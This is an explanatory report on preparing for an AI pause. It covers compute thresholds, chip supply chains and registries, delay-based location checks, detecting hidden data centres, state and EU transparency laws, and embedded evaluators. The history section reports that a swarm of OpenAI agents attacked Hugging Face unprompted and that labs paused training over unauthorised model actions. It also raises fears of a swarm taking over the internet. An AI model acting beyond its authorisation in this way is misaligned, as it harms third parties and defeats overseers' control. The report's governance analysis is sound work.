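# Preparing for a possible AI pause: transparency, government capacity, off-switches, evaluations and treaty drafting

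## What an AI pause would stop and what it would depend on

An AI pause is a temporary, enforced stop to training or improving artificial intelligence models above a stated level. It would apply to frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A few companies build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and several Chinese developers some way behind. Supporters of a pause fear that such models could escape human control, or help someone make a biological weapon, before researchers know how to prevent either. Opponents usually reply that whoever keeps going while others stop will take the lead. By December 2026 no government had ordered a pause.

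A company can stop its own AI training at any time, but governments largely lack the information, legal powers and equipment they would need to stop all companies in several countries and verify that they had stopped. Much of the work on a pause is therefore about preparation, which has to start with deciding which activities the pause would cover.

### How developers make and use a frontier model

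A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model on thousands of chips and keeps adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. The pretrained model does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so the developer trains it further in post-training. The model first trains on worked examples. It then attempts tasks such as programming jobs, and the developer reinforces whatever led to good results, which is called reinforcement learning. In inference, or ordinary use, the parameters stay fixed while the model produces output for customers or the company's own staff.

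Some of that output goes into making the next model. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark say that the company's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into production. They think it likely that AI development will become substantially automated while people still choose the research directions. A further step would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. In that case, they write, the supply of compute (the processing work that chips do) and the discovery of more efficient methods would set the speed of progress.

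A pause could cover any of these activities. Most proposals begin with pretraining, which uses many chips for a long time and is hard to hide. But post-training also raises capability, and stopping training alone would leave every existing model in use, including as a research assistant. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, therefore separate the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict post-training and inference. They argue that which capacity matters depends on timing, because if dangerous models already exist, limits on training come too late and the authorities have to control use. Models already write most of a leading developer's code, so if a pause covered only large training runs, companies could keep using them to look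 for better methods and would resume training with more advanced techniques.

### Pause, halt and pacing

A pause is meant to end, whereas a halt has no end date and the authorities lift it only when agreed safety conditions are met. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, calls for this kind of halt, a prohibition that stays until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the word common with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

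Pacing AI development is gentler on developers than pausing it, but arguably harder to check. An inspector can, at least in principle, see that a cluster of chips is idle. But to judge whether a company is improving its models at an acceptable rate, the inspector needs some measure of capability and a view of the work inside the company.

"Off-switch" also has two meanings. MIRI uses "Off Switch" for the combined technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt frontier development. Engineers more often mean a hardware off-switch, a mechanism in a chip or data centre that stops or limits computation when permission lapses. A state could have working hardware off-switches but nobody with the authority to use them. Barnett and colleagues' list of 35 interventions includes "chip kill-switches" only as an example under one entry.

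### Drawing the line with compute

A rule that applies above a stated level can set that level in compute, because developers can estimate compute in advance. People worry about capability, but nobody can measure a model's capability before the model exists. The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and a compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies.

The usual estimate comes from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

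training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is roughly the number of operations the chips do per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and gets about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A smaller model can take more compute if it is trained on more tokens. Another model in the guidelines has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, and it took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

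The formula works best for pretraining dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one prediction pass to generate the model's attempt, another to compare it with a reference model, and then the usual computation for training on it. If the developer trains on every generated token, the total is about ten operations per parameter per token instead of six.

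An outside monitor may know nothing about a model's parameters or tokens but a fair amount about the chips used to train it. For that case, the same guidelines give a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At about 40% of that, each chip does 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and 100,000 of them do 4 × 10^19. They reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A thousand chips reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

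Lowering the threshold a hundredfold brings sites a hundred times smaller under the rule. Few organisations own 100,000 advanced chips in one place, and such a site is hard to hide. A thousand would fit in a corner of an ordinary commercial data centre, so the authorities would have far more places to search. A smaller site can also reach the same threshold by running for longer. A thousand of these chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 289 days, so the authorities would have to monitor smaller sites during a year-long pause than during a month-long one, even at the same threshold.

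There will be pressure to lower the compute threshold, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Barnett and colleagues concede that if the compute needed for dangerous work falls far enough, monitoring might have to extend to consumer computers. Several plans for a halt therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well as the use of chips.

The effect of a pause would also depend heavily on what compute the rule counts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced ones. Crossing that threshold brings extra duties but doesn't require the developer to stop. The Commission counts the compute that generates private synthetic training data, even data the developer discards. It doesn't count exploratory research that only teaches the staff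 something, or the training of a "parent" model whose knowledge the developer transfers to a new one (distillation). Those exclusions may be reasonable for deciding which models need safety paperwork, but a pause that copied them would leave two large gaps, because a company could keep improving its methods and keep distilling the strong models it already had.

### The chain of dependence

Suppose several governments agree to ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP once some danger appears. For the ban to work, people have to do seven things, mostly in this order.

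1. Define the rule. The text has to say whether the limit covers post-training, synthetic data and the use of models for research, or only pretraining.
2. Find who is covered. A month-long run at that level needs about 10,000 H100-class chips, so the authorities must know where groups of that size are and who controls them.
3. Detect the trigger, meaning the test result or event that, by prior agreement, sets off the pause.
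4. Order the stop. An official needs the legal power to do so, and enough expertise to use it on evidence that the companies will dispute.
5. Carry it out, either through the company's engineers or through a hardware off-switch.
6. Check it. Each party wants proof that its rivals' chips are idle or doing permitted work, and that no hidden capacity exists.
7. Decide when to resume. Somebody has to judge whether the conditions for lifting the pause hold.

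A failure early in the chain undermines the steps that follow. For example, inspectors who have found only some of the chips can certify that those are idle but cannot vouch for the rest. The last item, an agreed way to end the pause, gets less attention than it deserves. Without one, a pause either becomes an indefinite halt that nobody agreed to or collapses when the first participant loses patience.

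Anthropic similarly says that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and that well-resourced laboratories in several countries must stop under the same conditions and be able to verify each other's compliance. It considers this harder than past arms control because developers can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and because whoever secretly continues may gain the lead. One laboratory could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would change little except who leads.

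### What different plans need

Plans differ in how much they depend on the whole chain. Barnett and colleagues compared two of their own plans with three published by others: *A Narrow Path* (2024) by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Aguirre, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Plan | What it would stop | What it chiefly relies on |
|---|---|---|
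| Last-minute Wake-up | Further growth in AI capabilities, after serious harm has occurred | Emergency shutdown, then worldwide monitoring of compute, limits on algorithm research and tight security around existing models |
| Chip Production Moratorium | Production of new AI chips | Monitoring or closure of advanced chip factories |
| A Narrow Path | Development of superintelligence, for two decades | A treaty, licences tied to compute thresholds, and bans on capabilities such as self-improvement |
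| Keep the Future Human | Smarter-than-human systems that are both autonomous and general | Compute limits that the chips themselves enforce, and stricter liability |
| Superintelligence Strategy | Rival states' destabilising AI projects | Threats of sabotage, export controls, and security for models and algorithmic secrets |

The moratorium on chip production requires the least intrusion. Advanced chips come from a few dozen large, fragile and expensive factories, and a rival state can see from outside whether they are running, so nobody has to inspect a data centre or read a company's code. But the moratorium does nothing about chips already sold, so it becomes less useful with each year of delay. Last-minute Wake-up would be the most intrusive, because it assumes that governments wait until the harm is plain. By then, dangerous models may exist and authorities may have to restrict training,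 post-training and inference.

Barnett and colleagues also graded each intervention for technical readiness as of mid-2025, and they describe their assessments as preliminary. They gave a "high" grade, meaning no technological hurdle, to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, setting compute thresholds and shutting chip factories. They gave a "low" grade, meaning that no working prototype exists or that important details remain undefined, to chips that report their own location, chips that enforce limits on their use, and software that monitors workloads. Roughly, the measures that were ready are ones inspectors and customs officers could carry out, while the technology that would reduce the need for inspectors still had to be developed. The grades don't measure governments' willingness to act. No government has shown any wish to close a chip factory, for example, although it is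 technically possible.

All five plans need substantial control over compute, through tracking, monitoring or limits on manufacture. Most also need to keep powerful models from spreading, because a model cannot be recalled once anyone can download it.

### From the 2023 letter to 12 September 2026

The idea of a pause reached the general public through the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using training compute to measure which systems were "more powerful" and said that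 products already on the market could stay there. The institute also admitted that the governance work it wanted, including the tracking of large pools of compute, would take longer than six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, but the laboratories carried on training.

Amodei writes that a pause made little sense at the time because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones. He still opposed the idea in August 2025, when he told John Collison in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that geopolitical rivals and the money at stake made stopping impossible.

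The companies' tone changed in the summer of 2026. In June Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. A week or so later 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that governments and companies must build the means to coordinate before they need them, because in an emergency they would otherwise fail to coordinate or resort to much worse methods. Preparation commits nobody to a slowdown, so people who disagree about the need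 for one can still support it.

Fortune (2026) reported that by 9 September OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning, and members of Congress were demanding action. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI was playing a growing part in building its own successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed an hour later, and Sam Altman of OpenAI did so at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

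Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The rest of the plan depends on other people. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed further. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would expose the plan as a bid for favourable regulation.

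The four executives endorsed pacing, which is much less than the 2023 letter asked for. Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid, but slower than it could be (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Amodei included a full "pause" among the agreements that rival governments might one day reach, but ranked it the hardest.

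## Finding and counting AI chips

To stop large training runs, a government has to control something that developers need and cannot easily hide. AI chips are easier to track than algorithms and data, which anyone can copy, or researchers, who can work almost anywhere. A few companies make the chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and developers run them by the thousand in buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. To control the chips, a government first needs a list of where they are and a way to check it.

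### A narrow supply chain

The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors. Its share was over 90% in 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside it and supplies data fast enough to keep it working. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. TSMC also dominates packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one chip.

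Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that governments could feasibly monitor production at so few plants, and could halt it if monitoring failed. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) They also think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would have to be too large and complex.

Counting chips at the factory is not enough, though. CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. An inspector at the factory could have counted those chips correctly but recorded the wrong owner. Chinese manufacturers also make some AI chips, so a worldwide count would need China's cooperation.

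### What a registry would record

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the basic method, in which the authorities locate each chip once, either at the factory or by inspecting a data centre that has declared its chips, and then keep track of it. No such registry covers all AI chips today, but it is fairly easy to see what one would contain.

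An AI chip made at TSMC starts as one of several dozen on a silicon wafer, and the registry's first entry is the number of working processors from that wafer. The packaging plant gives each finished chip a serial number. The designer, such as Nvidia, can also store a secret cryptographic key in the chip. The registry keeps the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signed message came from that chip.

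A manufacturer then mounts the chip in a server, often with seven others, and the registry links the chip's serial number to the server's and records the buyer. When the server ships, the seller enters its destination and expected arrival date. The data centre confirms delivery and gives its address and operator, who may not be the owner. If the owner later sells the chip, moves it or sends it for repair, both sides report the transfer. At the end of the chip's life, a witness confirms that it has been destroyed, because otherwise an owner could report it as scrap and keep using it.

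The registry is useful mainly because its entries have to account for every chip made. Suppose the packaging plants report 100,000 chips in a year. Data centres report 97,000 installed, shippers and warehouses hold 1,500, and witnesses have confirmed the destruction of 200. That leaves 1,300 chips for inspectors to look for, and the last entry for each one shows whom to ask first.

American law already controls exports of these chips, but the government learns little about what happens to them afterwards. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department use its existing powers to require a notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or changes the ownership of a controlled chip. These notices would help track chips abroad, but they wouldn't cover the beginning or end of a chip's life, or chips that stay in the United States.

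### Measuring distance by delay

A registry relies on people telling the truth, so somebody has to check the entries. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart note that governments could start doing this immediately, if the owners let them in.

The alternative is to check from a distance. Satellite navigation won't do, because its signals barely reach indoors and are easy to fake. The leading method uses the time that a message takes to reach the chip and come back:

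1. The authority sets up "landmark" servers that it trusts, at places it knows exactly.
2. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key in the registry.
5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

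The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The conversion works because no signal can outrun light, which travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The message goes there and back, so

maximum distance in km ≈ 100 × round-trip delay in milliseconds

Suppose the registry lists a chip at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, about 30 km from a landmark server in Singapore. Light in a straight fibre-optic cable would cover the round trip in 0.3 milliseconds, but real cables take detours, and network equipment and signing the reply add delays. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km from the server. A circle of that radius covers Singapore, most of peninsular Malaysia and a good part of Sumatra, so the test cannot identify the building or even the country. It does rule out China,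 because a reply from Hainan, China's southernmost province, nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, would take about 20 milliseconds.

Each further millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the uncertainty. A cautious inspector would use 150 km, because a few special links carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. The circle in the example then grows to 750 km. More landmark servers help narrow down the chip's location, because it must lie where all their circles overlap.

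A commentary in the Washington Examiner pointed out that a smuggler can add delay to a signal but can't remove it, so interference only makes the circle where the chip could be larger and more suspicious. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's secret key as the method's main weakness. Someone who extracted the key could put another device near the landmark server to answer in the chip's place.

The method also works only when the chip is switched on and connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that the method reveals little during shipping and storage. It suggests using the method as a first check, followed by video or a visit when something looks wrong.

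Much of the technology for verifying a chip's location exists. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, which can already prove its identity cryptographically. An earlier study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that setting up a software-only system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million, which is very little next to the price of the chips.

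Export officials mostly want to know whether a chip has gone to China, and locating it within a 500 km circle is often good enough for that. Inspectors monitoring a pause would want to know that the chip is still in the declared building. A nearby server with a direct connection would only partly help, because every millisecond the chip spends on signing still adds 100 km to its possible distance. For a pause, the delay test seems more useful for detecting chips that have left the region than for replacing on-site counts.

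### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The main US attempt to make such checks compulsory is the *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Representative Bill Huizenga's version 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

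A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December, with a House vote possible the same week. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill adds requirements for businesses to track their chips. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the drafters took language from the Chip Security Act.

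Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered for the defence bill in June, gives a good idea of how the Act would work. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Location checks based on signal delay are one permitted mechanism. The department could instead accept periodic on-site audits, or regular statements from a trusted American company that keeps control of the chips. It could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, but it wouldn't have to.

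Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips, or a mechanism such as a kill switch that could hinder how they work. The department may waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much. The Act is aimed at smuggling, and its requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States, where the leading American developers do much of their training. Supporters of a pause would need a separate law to make the same checks there.

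*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes other criticisms of the bill. Rehman says she has no legal training, but her reading of the text holds up. The original bill gave the department 180 days to require the mechanisms, and the later versions give it a year, so a law passed this December might change nothing until December 2027. The bill requires only "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors also visit at random or at short notice, which leaves no time to move evidence. She would also make the record of locations compulsory, because a future treaty could use it.

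The bill became weaker in another way between March and June. The March version, which Rehman quotes, required the department to write a rule making companies report any chip whose mechanism cannot confirm that it has stayed out of forbidden countries. In Huizenga's June text, the rule "may include" that requirement, so companies might not have to report failed location checks. That would make the checks much less useful.

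Opponents doubt that the checks would work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls location verification unreliable and compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a phone-encryption device with built-in government access that the US government promoted in the 1990s. A researcher found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994, and hardly anyone used it. The comparison is weaker for a test in which the chip only signs a random number than it would be for a chip that officials could switch off remotely. Even so, any extra software gives attackers another possible target.

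In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and confirmed that it could show which country a chip is in. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist by training and a cosponsor of the Act, says that Nvidia's staff told him privately about chip tracking, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. Its trade association had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March.

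The company also says that little smuggling takes place. But C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through several channels despite years of export controls. Even small-scale smuggling would matter more for a pause than for export policy, because a few thousand chips would barely add to China's total but could be enough for a forbidden training run.

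### Reports from data centres and cloud companies

A government can also require the owners of large clusters to report them. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in September 2024, under an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. American companies would have had to file quarterly reports if they had, or planned to have within six months, a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The rule would also have applied to anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule, and it never took effect.

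The proposed rule's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would have been too high for most pauses. Reaching it takes about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, ten times as many as a month-long training run of 10^25 FLOP needs.

Reports from owners also miss anyone who rents, such as a developer who hires thousands of chips from a cloud company for a few weeks. Cloud companies know who pays them, so the usual proposal is a "know your customer" duty, like the one banks have, to verify customers' identities and report large jobs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version that covered foreign customers training large models that could be used for cyberattacks, but it had not finalised the rule when Biden left office.

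Any such rule needs one office to add up the reports. If a customer rents 3,000 chips from each of four companies, each company sees an ordinary order, and only an office with all four reports can see that the customer has 12,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart expect this problem to grow, because better methods of distributed training let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each work together on one model. For the same reason, they would rather track chips than data centres.

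Congress may bring part of the idea back. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the December defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Licensing would at least oblige some cloud companies to ask who and where their customers are.

### Searching from outside

Registries and reports cover what people declare. To find chips or data centres that the monitoring authority does not know about, investigators have to look for traces.

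Paper records are a good start. The research group Epoch AI searches building permits, company documents and satellite images for large AI data centres, and separately estimates who owns the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use its counts. Epoch AI had found the buildings that house about three million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. It only looked for large sites that it could verify from public sources, so a government with legal powers could presumably find many more.

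It is easier to trace who owns the chips than which buildings they are in. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the chips to a particular company. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, without naming a company, and 3.4 million to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that investigators could trace most of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They give no error margins, but an error of just 5% in the worldwide total would be a million chips, as many as they suppose are missing.

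Satellite images can reveal large AI data centres by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. The machines need only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but removing the heat takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

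The researcher Joshua Clymer tested this with a program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, and better software might recognise some of them. But Koopmanschap and Barten's figures show that smaller sites do look more ordinary. The last column shows how long each cluster would need for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, with the chips at about 40% of their peak speed.

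| H100-class chips | Steady power use | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide with at least this power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 289 days |

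The number of data centres comes from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who were only 70% confident in the range for sites above 10 megawatts and thought it was probably too low. They had no figure for one megawatt, so the range in the middle row lies between the other two.

Electricity records provide a second clue, because AI chips draw nearly the same power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, some of which use as much as 500 megawatts. An AI cluster that draws only 100 kilowatts cannot be picked out from millions of ordinary businesses. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation, and its records do not cover sites that generate their own power. Still, a building that looks normal from above may have unusual electricity records, so the two methods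 together find more than either does alone.

### Why small hidden clusters are the hardest problem

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, examines which part of enforcement fails first as dangerous training needs fewer chips. Their principle is that the authorities must control any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement. They divide this into three tasks: stop misuse of chips in monitored data centres ("prevent escape"), bring every new chip into such a data centre ("prevent uncontrolled resource acquisition"), and find existing chips that nobody declared ("detect hidden capacity"). For each task they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold at which a policy stops working.

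Preventing escape remains workable as the threshold falls. The authorities already know where the chips are and monitor each one, so the number needed for a violation hardly matters. If they still have doubts, they can cut power to the whole building. A lower threshold brings in more companies and costs more to enforce, but Koopmanschap and Barten see no size at which control becomes impossible.

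Controlling new chips also stays feasible, because they all come from a few factories. Thefts in transit would matter more if a violation took fewer chips, and if it took few enough, a group might manage with cruder chips from a small secret factory. But that factory would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips, so detecting data centres would become infeasible before controlling factories did.

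Smaller sites are harder to detect because they have fewer distinctive features and resemble far more buildings. A site with fewer staff also leaves less paperwork and has fewer potential whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators can find most clusters of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is hiding them, but that detection gets much worse below that size. If a state deliberately conceals its chips, they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

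Existing plans cover clusters much smaller than satellites can find. MIRI's 2025 draft international agreement would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. *A Narrow Path* sets its ban at 10^27 FLOP but starts regulating clusters at 10^17 FLOP per second, which is about 100 H100s at peak speed. *Keep the Future Human* sets the same ban and starts regulating at about 1,000 H100s. Such rules can work for owners who declare their chips, but they give little protection against an owner who doesn't.

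The thresholds will probably have to fall further as algorithms improve, and newer chips fit the same compute into a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus mostly on preventing escape from the system and less on finding what is outside it. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't want all research to move to detection, because progress there may be harder.

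The paper's figure of 10,000 chips rests on Clymer's analysis alone, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. The paper also leaves out consumer chips, which would make the problem worse. It sets aside legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. These problems could defeat an agreement well before the limits of satellite images do.

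If the authorities control new chips, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock cannot grow after that. A million missing chips as powerful as the H100 would need about 1,000 megawatts, so they are unlikely to be in one place, but they could be spread across a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. There is a good reason to start a registry now, before any agreement exists: it would keep more chips from going missing, although it would not find those already hidden.

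## Seeing inside AI companies

A complete chip registry would show where the computing power is, but not what its owners do with it. A data centre with 100,000 chips could be answering customers' questions, training a new model or running thousands of AI agents that look for better training methods. To order a pause and later enforce it, officials would need to know at least six things about each leading developer:

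1. Which models it has trained or is training, and with how much compute. The EU requires notice of this for models headed for its market, but no American law makes a company announce a training run.
2. What those models can do. Developers publish test results when they release a model, and California and the EU oblige them to report on the risks.
3. How it uses models internally. California's emergency office receives a summary of the risks, normally every three months.
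4. How much of its research AI does, and how much faster the research has become. No law asks for this, so outsiders depend on what companies and the evaluators they invite decide to publish.
5. What has gone wrong. California and the EU set deadlines for reporting the worst incidents, and New York will from January.
6. What it plans to train next, and how it divides its compute between safety and capability. No outsider reliably gets this.

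### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who breach them. A voluntary code of practice explains in detail how to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

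| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Normally above 10^25 FLOP |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
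| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model. It may redact trade secrets and information that would harm security if published, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

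The summaries about internal use are probably the most useful part for a pause, because a model can help build its successor for months before any customer sees it. But they go to one state's emergency office, and the public has no right to read them. A federal official deciding on a pause would not automatically see them either.

The EU gets earlier warning. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that a model will cross it, and companies generally know this before a large training run begins. But the AI Act mostly leaves out models that a company uses only internally. If a developer used its best model only to automate its own research, the Commission might not be notified.

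The American penalties are also small. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A $1 million fine would matter very little to a company of that size, although the European maximum would be a significant expense.

### Evaluators with a desk and a laptop

Embedded evaluators could supply some of what the laws leave out. When Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September, he said they would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. He gave the example of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models.

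METR already had some experience of this. In a month-long pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The arrangement at Anthropic is supposed to be continuous.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

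METR publishes its results instead of delivering them to a regulator. Anthropic cannot veto a finding, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. METR can disclose that Anthropic required redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material.

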